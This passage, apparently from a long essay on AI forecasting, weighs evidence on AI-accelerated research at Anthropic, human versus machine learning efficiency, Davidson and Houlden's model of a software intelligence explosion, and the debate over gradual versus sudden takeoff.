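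METR, an outside organization, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index of test scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI, though with great uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant.

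In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own gain in productivity at around twelvefold. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but even an accurate figure of that size would be compatible with a much smaller effect on the company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take

0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time, so progress would only double. This is Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a case of it inside the company, where people reviewing code have become the bottleneck now that Claude writes so much.

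According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Readers also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

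All this fits a moderate version of Erdil's forecast. AI systems learned software engineering and the more routine parts of AI research early. They have been slower to learn to choose problems and judge results, although these skills are no older than the others and did no more for our ancestors' fitness.

### Robots

If the forecast is right, automation of physical work should also lag. This fits the evidence so far, since mechanics, plumbers and surgeons still do their jobs largely by hand. Self-driving cars are a partial exception, because driving depends on perception and quick reactions. Narayanan notes that they are already much safer than human drivers, but progress was slow, as Waymo began testing them on public roads more than 15 years ago.

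Success at programming a robot can make AI seem better at physical work than it is. In Project Fetch, Anthropic had teams of employees, some with Claude's help and some without, program a robot dog to retrieve a beach ball. It later had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt many of the steps alone, such as connecting to the dog's sensors and writing a program to detect the ball. Claude also wrote a program to control the dog, which worked as intended. These steps are software tasks, and Anthropic left out the step that required holding a physical controller.

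The slower progress of robots is weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because a shortage of training data would produce the same lag. The internet holds an enormous amount of text and code but very little information about how much force a plumber's hand applies to a stiff valve. If robots learned quickly once someone had collected this kind of data, that would support the data explanation, as happened with vision.

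### What it costs to play chess like Kasparov

Chess allows a rough comparison of how much computation a brain and a program use to play equally well. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post from August 2020, examines how slow a computer could be and play at that level with better software.

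The study ran 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, and slower versions of itself and older programs, varying how many positions each could examine to get a rating for each speed. Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at about 68 million instructions per second. The 100-megahertz 486, a desktop processor released in 1994, could run 70 million. The study's estimate of the error in the computing speeds is perhaps 20 per cent, but it held memory constant, which may be unrealistic for such an old machine. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the program still rated about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop computer.

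Take 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the middle of Erdil's range for the brain, and a move that takes three minutes. The brain performs

10¹⁵ × 180 = 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

while the 486 performs

6.8 × 10⁷ × 180 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰,

about 15 million times fewer. An instruction is not the same as a floating-point operation, but no reasonable conversion would remove a gap of seven orders of magnitude.

Even a gap that large doesn't prove that a learning algorithm could be vastly more efficient than the brain, because Stockfish 8 doesn't learn. Programmers wrote its rules for judging a position and designed its search, drawing on centuries of human play and decades of computer chess. The 15 million figure excludes all the work of discovering those rules. It also counts the whole of Kasparov's brain as working on chess, including the parts that controlled his posture and recognised the pieces.

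Leela Chess Zero is a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. On an old processor, it needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to play at a rating of 3,000. Training a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it.

Chess is also a closed problem with fixed rules, so a designer can leave out everything a program doesn't need to play it. But a researcher doesn't know in advance which skills the next problem will need, and a program that could learn any of them would need much of the machinery that Stockfish lacks. Chess does show that brains can be extremely inefficient at a particular recent skill, as they are at multiplying 47 by 36.

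### High scores and efficient learning

Unlike Stockfish 8, AI systems that beat mathematicians at FrontierMath learn, but their scores don't measure how efficiently they learn. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by one estimate. That is about 500 times 10²⁴ FLOP, the middle of Erdil's range for the computation in a person's first 30 years.

A simple model shows what can follow from such figures. Suppose skill depends only on training efficiency multiplied by computation. If the system and the person are equally skilled, then

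efficiency of the system ÷ efficiency of the brain = 10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 1/500.

If the system is more skilled, the ratio is higher than 1/500, but it could be 1/100 or 10. So a system that uses 500 times the computation and beats a person may still have a much worse learning algorithm than the brain's. Erdil's range for a lifetime's computation, 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, puts the 1/500 figure anywhere between 1/5,000 and 1/50.

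The two totals also cover different kinds of learning. Grok 4's includes law, medicine and many languages, while the human's includes learning to walk. If only a tenth of Grok 4's training went into what one researcher knows, the computation ratio would fall from 500 to 50. Nobody knows the right share, since what a system learns from one subject often helps with another, so these totals are not enough to rank the two algorithms, even roughly.

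Students and language models both learn from solutions that took mathematicians centuries to find, but students see far fewer of them. Sutskever's argument that people are better learners rests on this difference, which a model's high score does not reduce.

Erdil suggests where the brain's advantage might lie. With 10¹⁴ synapses, it is far larger than its computation would normally allow. A common rule of thumb for language models is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, and each token costs about six operations per parameter. A conventional network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would then need

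6 × 10¹⁴ × (20 × 10¹⁴) = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP,

about a million times a lifetime's total. Erdil infers that the brain must be very sparse, meaning that only a small part of it is active at any moment. He thinks it may also save on experience by generating some of its own training data and by concentrating its effort where it matters most. If so, the brain's learning algorithm is good in ways that have nothing to do with foraging in particular, which suits the view that selection rewarded general learning.

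Few studies directly compare the sample efficiency of people and AI systems. In the disguised video game that Dubey and colleagues devised, an AI agent needed hundreds of times more actions than people did, but the agent dates from 2018. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which Ou and Burnham of Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play a complex board game repeatedly. The models could write down what they had learned after each attempt, but had not improved after 30 attempts.

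Most people would expect to improve at a new game in far fewer than 30 attempts, although Kirgis and colleagues give no human scores for this one. The test also put the models at a disadvantage, because they could learn only from their notes. A person's synapses change with every game, while a model's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training. The models may be poor at using notes, but their training algorithms might still learn the game well if developers ran them on the same 30 attempts.

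## How much room for better learning algorithms does the mismatch imply?

Comparing people with current AI systems can show which learns from less data, but not how good a learner could become. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this limit in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software on a fixed stock of computers. This progress has to stop when the software cannot get any better, so their model had to include how much room for improvement remains.

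They estimate the distance to that limit in two steps, with human learning as the intermediate point. Their model starts with an AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that training this AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP and that, once trained, it does as much research per operation as a brain. A person's first 30 years take about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the AI's training is 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They widen this to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty. They then add the distance from human learning to the best possible learning, which is the only part that the objective mismatch could affect.

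### Seven advantages over a human lifetime

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a machine might learn more efficiently than a person, and guess at the size of each.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Much more experience for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| More of that experience spent on relevant subjects | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1.0 |
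| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1.0 |

If the gains multiply, the low end is

10 × 3⁶ ≈ 7,300, or about 4 OOMs,

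and the high end is

10⁵ × 10 × 300 × 100 × 10 × 30 × 10 = 9 × 10¹³, or about 14 OOMs.

Davidson and Houlden thought 14 OOMs was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced the upper figure to 10. An earlier version of the paper gave the upper figure before this reduction as 12. When a reader pointed out that the ranges added up to 14, Davidson corrected the sum but kept the reduced figure at 10. The final range of 4 to 10 OOMs is therefore partly a judgement about what sounds reasonable.

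The first row has the largest figure and the most explicit calculation. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens for each parameter, the brain has far too many synapses for the amount of data it receives. It has 10¹⁴ synapses, but at one piece of data a second, it receives only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years. Tamay Besiroglu, who did the calculation for the paper, found that a network of the right size could match the brain with 4.5 OOMs less computation.

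Taken literally, this is hard to believe. Reducing 10²⁴ FLOP by 4.5 OOMs leaves about 3 × 10¹⁹. By the same rule, and at six operations per parameter for each token, that pays for a network with N parameters, where

6 × N × 20N = 3 × 10¹⁹, so N ≈ 500 million.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was about three times that size and could not do an adult's job. Either the rule for language models does not apply to brains, or a second of human experience contains much more than a token does. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's best ratio of experience to synapses might be completely different.

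Better teaching material means explanations like those an outstanding teacher produces with a lot of effort, and eventually demonstrations by AI systems that are better than any person. The brain's physical constraints are mostly about wiring. Its signals travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts using only what is happening nearby, whereas AI training can adjust every connection in a network at once. But computer chips have constraints too, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and learning algorithm evolved together. Coordination differs because people have to put their thoughts into words, while copies of an AI might exchange their internal states directly.

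### Where the mismatch could fit

Davidson and Houlden have no row for the gain available because evolution selected for fitness instead of research. Three of their rows could include such a gain, but they give only other reasons for those rows.

One factor is the share of a life that people spend on relevant learning. An expert in machine learning studies for at most eight hours a day, and has also spent time on history and poetry. Someone who could study all day would get three times as much done, which is where the lower figure of 3 comes from. This limit is partly a result of natural selection, since people evolved to need sleep, food and friends. But the gain comes from spending more time on relevant material, not from a better learning algorithm. AI developers already have part of this gain, because they choose the training data and can run the training day and night. The other sixteen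 hours also include some useful learning. If Pinker is right that people understand abstractions by analogy with space and force, stacking blocks as a toddler gives a person some preparation for physics.

Human variation is a better candidate. Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best existing mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise a person's intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They convert this into computation with a rough estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth 30 points:

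2^(100 ÷ 30) ≈ 10.

This gain comes from the mismatch only if helpful variants stayed uncommon because they did little for fitness. If people differ mainly because harmful mutations keep appearing, then selection already favored the helpful variants but had not yet removed all the harmful ones.

Davidson and Houlden justify this row by the limits of evolution as a designer rather than by the mismatch, even though the basic learning algorithm is where one would most expect to find the mismatch. Evolution searches blindly and gets stuck with bad designs, such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it began. It also has to fit the whole algorithm into a genome. Bostrom and Sandberg would call both of these limits evolutionary restrictions. These limits would apply even if the best mathematicians had always had the most children. The mismatch could add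 to them, because selection for fitness would not have kept an improvement that was useful only for research.

Assigning all three rows entirely to the mismatch gives an upper reading of its effect:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 10 × 10 × 30 = 3,000, or 1.4 to 3.5 OOMs.

Excluding the choice of what to study reduces this to 9–300 times (1.0–2.5 OOMs). Even that range probably counts some of the improvement twice, since combining the best human variants would be one way to improve the basic algorithm.

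None of the seven ranges includes 1, which would mean no gain. Someone who believes that selection for general learning left the brain well suited to research might set the three rows to 1, but the other four would still multiply to between 2.4 and 10.5 OOMs before any reduction for double counting. On these figures, most of the headroom above human learning comes from short lives, mediocre teaching and slow wiring, which would limit mathematicians as much as foragers, and not from what evolution selected for.

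The first row probably isn't part of the mismatch. A brain with far more synapses than experience uses computation inefficiently so that it can learn a lot from a little, as a forager had to. But an animal that evolved purely to do mathematics would need to make the same tradeoff if it had only 30 years to learn it.

### How much can the ranges bear?

A reader of the paper asked Davidson why a better basic algorithm would give a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one, since the known laws of physics hardly constrain the answer. Davidson replied that this row was essentially a catch-all for other possible improvements and was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about how learning might surpass the brain's, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He agreed that the estimates of the limits were especially speculative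 and that a much wider range would be fair.

He still thought the exercise was informative, because the interviews might have turned up no large improvements but turned up several. That is some evidence that headroom exists, but much weaker evidence about whether it is 4 OOMs or 10, and weaker still about how much of it comes from the mismatch. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a similar total of about 12 OOMs of possible software progress, but it takes its estimate of the distance beyond human learning from Davidson and Houlden, so it does not confirm their figure.

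Past progress in AI gives some reason for caution. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and found no clear case of a much larger fall. But Davidson and Houlden are estimating how much more an algorithm could learn from the same computation. They would call an algorithm 4 OOMs better than human learning if it got as much out of 10²⁴ FLOP as human learning would get out of 10²⁸, not if it reached human skill with 10²⁰. They expect reductions in the computation needed for a given skill to run out sooner, because at some point there is too little computation to learn anything complicated. Epoch's figure and the 4.5 OOMs that Besiroglu calculated for the first row are both reductions of this kind, so neither measures quite what Davidson and Houlden are estimating.

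### What extra headroom does to the speed of progress

In Davidson and Houlden's model, whether AI progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement in the AI researchers more than offsets the extra difficulty of finding the next one, and slows if r is below 1. The median estimate for r when AI first automates AI research is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

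Improvements become harder to find as software approaches its limit. The model represents this by letting r fall evenly to zero over D, the distance to the limit in OOMs. After x OOMs of progress,

r = r₀ × (1 − x ÷ D),

where r₀ is the starting value. Acceleration ends when r reaches 1, so it lasts for

x = D × (1 − 1 ÷ r₀).

The estimated headroom, D, ranges from 6 to 16 OOMs, which is the sum of the 2 to 6 needed to catch up with human learning and the 4 to 10 beyond it. With the median values, D = 11 and r₀ = 1.2, acceleration lasts for 1.8 OOMs, and each further OOM of headroom extends this by 0.17 OOMs. If r₀ is 2.4 instead, acceleration lasts for 6.4 OOMs, and each further OOM of headroom adds 0.58. If r₀ is below 1, progress never accelerates, however much headroom there is.

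The formula gives how long the acceleration lasts but not how strong it is. For that, the model has a rule that each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by

2^(p × (1 − 1 ÷ r)),

where p, with a median of 0.3, reflects how much it helps to add more researchers working in parallel. Following the rule step by step from r₀ = 1.2, the pace rises by only about 15 per cent before it starts to fall. From r₀ = 2.4 it rises seven- or eightfold. If D were 3.5 OOMs smaller, which removes the upper reading of the mismatch, the second figure would be about fourfold. All of this comes on top of an initial jump in the pace of software progress, with a median of eight times, when the AI researchers first start work. That jump does not depend on D.

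Headroom also matters in a less obvious way, through the estimate of r₀ itself. Davidson and Houlden first arrived at 1.7. They then reduced it to allow for the easy improvements that people and weaker AI systems will have made already, assuming about three OOMs of such progress and a limit about 10 OOMs away:

1.7 − 3 × (1.7 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.2.

With a limit 6.5 OOMs away, the same calculation gives an r₀ of 0.9, and progress slows from the start. So on the median assumptions, removing the upper estimate of the mismatch eliminates the short acceleration. Removing the lower estimate, 1.4 OOMs, leaves r₀ at about 1.1 and cuts the acceleration from 1.8 OOMs to 0.9.

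These results depend on r falling evenly, an assumption that Davidson and Houlden admit could be badly wrong in either direction. If r stayed near its starting value until software was close to the limit, almost every extra OOM of headroom would extend the acceleration by a full OOM. If r fell early, perhaps because further improvements required experiments too large for the available computers, extra headroom would add nothing. Across their full range of assumptions, they put the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace into one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of fitting in at least ten years at about 20 per cent. When Davidson raised the upper limit on headroom beyond human learning from 10 OOMs to 16, the chance of at least three years barely changed, while the chance of at least ten rose by about ten percentage points.

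Acceleration might also stop for a reason unrelated to headroom. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) highlights the generation time, the time it takes for an AI to produce its successor and for the successor to start work. In the simplest models with increasing returns, capability heads towards infinity by a definite date. That can't happen if every generation takes, say, a month, however large the improvements, because only a finite number of generations fit before that date. The generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Faster-than-exponential growth would therefore probably end when developers could no longer shorten the cycle, even if much better algorithms remained to be found.

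### The leap from chimpanzees to people

The mismatch also comes up in a separate dispute about whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden leap. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and one branch has since built cities and spacecraft. Some people expect AI to make a similar leap once it acquires whatever chimpanzees lack.

In 2018, Christiano argued that the human leap tells us little about AI, in part because chimpanzee evolution was not selecting for technology or science. Chimpanzees may have improved steadily at what helped them reproduce, while their ability to do science, which was not being selected for, could have changed abruptly when something else changed. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so a system at the chimpanzee stage should already be fairly useful, and each successor should be somewhat more useful. This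 gradual progress could still be very fast. Christiano counts progress as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo divides the argument into two questions. Are there simple changes to chimpanzees, or to other animals, that would make them much better at accumulating culture? And will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems? He gave a yes to the first question a probability of 50 per cent, and a yes to the second 30 per cent. If Christiano needs both, and the answers are independent, his argument has a

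0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent

chance of being right. A commenter pointed this out and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a leap. Ngo answered that he was not confident he had found the right questions, so his answers to them could not move him very far.

His doubts about the first question come partly from the way culture accumulates. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, it survives on average until the tenth attempt, because

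1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

At 95 per cent it survives until the twentieth. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable quite suddenly, even to a species already under selection for culture. In that case, the leap would come from the nature of culture rather than from what evolution selected for.

Ngo notes that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised them. He also doubts that developers can aim directly at usefulness. They may have to train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow. This doubt looks stronger now than when he raised it, because the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at research judgement. If research judgement improves only as a by-product of training for something else, it could arrive as abruptly as Christiano thinks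 technology did in human evolution.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the human leap was sudden because evolution "wasn't trying" to select for intelligence, not because it was dumb. He compared the leap to learning abstract algebra after years of physics. He would pick the algebra up quickly, and anyone who tested only his algebra would see a sudden jump, because he had been studying physics until then, rather than studying algebra badly. People will select for intelligence in AI, so Shah would expect gradual progress even from developers no cleverer than evolution, provided they kept judging their systems by how useful they were.

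Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, replied to Christiano in 2021. He agreed that neither chimpanzees nor humans had evolved to be useful, and that progress might look somewhat different when developers aim at usefulness. But he thought Christiano had gone from "AI development is different" to "AI development will be smooth" without an argument. He argued that human evolution is evidence about which designs are possible. Selection adds only a few genes at a time, and a modest number of them turned an ape adapted to chimpanzee problems into one that could master physics, chemistry and metallurgy. He concluded that some small changes to a learning algorithm must make many subjects learnable at once, and that AI researchers may find such a change.

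Yudkowsky adds that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary technology may have less than 10 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of our brain's machinery but have never come close to reaching the Moon. He also points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at Go, contained few new ideas but was far ahead of the previous trend.

His argument supports the possibility of a leap. It is weaker as evidence that one is likely, because human evolution is a single case and much of what happened was the accumulation of knowledge outside the brain. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Almost everything an ape learns is lost when it dies, so the first species to pass on a large share of its knowledge suddenly gained an enormous advantage. AI developers already carry data, code and trained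 networks over from one system to the next, so they have no such advantage left to gain.

### Large headroom without a leap

People who expect a leap often cite the mismatch as a reason to think machines could far surpass the brain, while Christiano uses it to argue that they will get there gradually. The two uses are compatible. In the terms introduced earlier, the headroom depends on how far research ability R at the fittest design falls short of the highest possible R, while the speed depends on whether F or R is being optimized. R can stand still for a million years and then jump when selection acts on F, but developers who work on R directly can cover the same distance in small steps. Even eleven OOMs could be covered by 37 successive doublings, none of which would look like a leap.

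Progress since 2023 has been closer to a climb than a jump, because the acceleration Epoch AI found with reasoning models was a change in the rate of progress. A jump could still come later. Davidson and Houlden's model can't help us judge whether one will, because it assumes smooth progress.

A leap in machine ability does not require learning algorithms much better than the brain's. Yudkowsky's point that small changes can have large effects could hold even if the brain were close to the best possible learner, since one small change might take a machine from well below the human level to slightly above it.

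### Are brains already close to the limit?

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be on 10 watts of power, in a skull that has to stay cool, with about 10 billion moments of experience to learn from. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the physical limits on energy use, hardware could improve by about another six after AI reached the human level. If the brain is already near those limits, most of the possible hardware improvement will have happened by the time AI catches up.

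Cannell's argument is most detailed about energy. He calculates the least energy that could carry the brain's signals along its wiring and perform the work of its synapses, and concludes that the brain is probably within about one OOM of the minimum for its size. A simpler calculation gives a gap of nearly six OOMs. Forethought estimates that ordinary computing could in principle reach 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, while the brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 20 watts, performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Cannell's gap is smaller because he includes the energy needed to move signals and to keep errors rare, and any working computer has to do both.

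Whoever is right about energy, the result concerns the brain's hardware, not its learning algorithm. A brain could waste no energy on each operation and still perform a thousand times more operations than it needs to learn calculus. Cannell has other arguments that bear more directly on the learning algorithm, but they have gaps.

He argues from vision that the brain's circuits are close to optimal. People recognise a complicated scene in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of processing, and artificial networks trained on natural images develop features like those in the first visual area of the cortex. Since he thinks the whole cortex uses one general method, he takes the efficiency of vision as evidence that the rest of the cortex is efficient too. But selection had longer to work on vision than on any other task. A general method could suit images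 very well and algebra rather badly, which is the difference the mismatch argument predicts.

Cannell argues that deep learning systems and brains both improve with experience according to a power law, and so belong to the same broad class of learner, which he considers the best possible. But one learner can need a thousand times as many examples as another in the same class, so this doesn't rule out improving data efficiency by three orders of magnitude.

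He also compares how much practice people and programs need. He estimates that a professional Go player plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training, and that the program AlphaZero reached champion level after about the same number. His figure for AlphaZero seems to be a mistake. He describes its training as about 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which makes 400 million positions, but he gives the total as 4 million. Unless the program saw the same positions many times, it needed about 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional. He also estimates that language systems built like GPT-3 would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to roughly match human performance.

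The correction makes people look better, which supports his claim that brains learn efficiently. But the comparison is still with the programs that existed when he wrote, not with the best possible learner.

Cannell's conclusion is also compatible with much of Davidson and Houlden's estimate. He treats the brain's power supply, cooling and 10 billion moments of experience as fixed, while several of their largest gains come from changing conditions like these. They disagree about the basic learning algorithm, in which Cannell sees no sign of inefficiency and Davidson and Houlden guess at a gain of 3 to 30 times.

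Even there, Cannell's claim mostly doesn't address the mismatch, because it is about how well the brain performs tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. For tasks that became valuable only recently, such as multiplying large numbers, he thinks there is quite a strong case that the brain's circuits are inefficient. He also excludes the methods people learn for discovering new physics or designing new AI algorithms, which he regards as software that culture is still rapidly improving.
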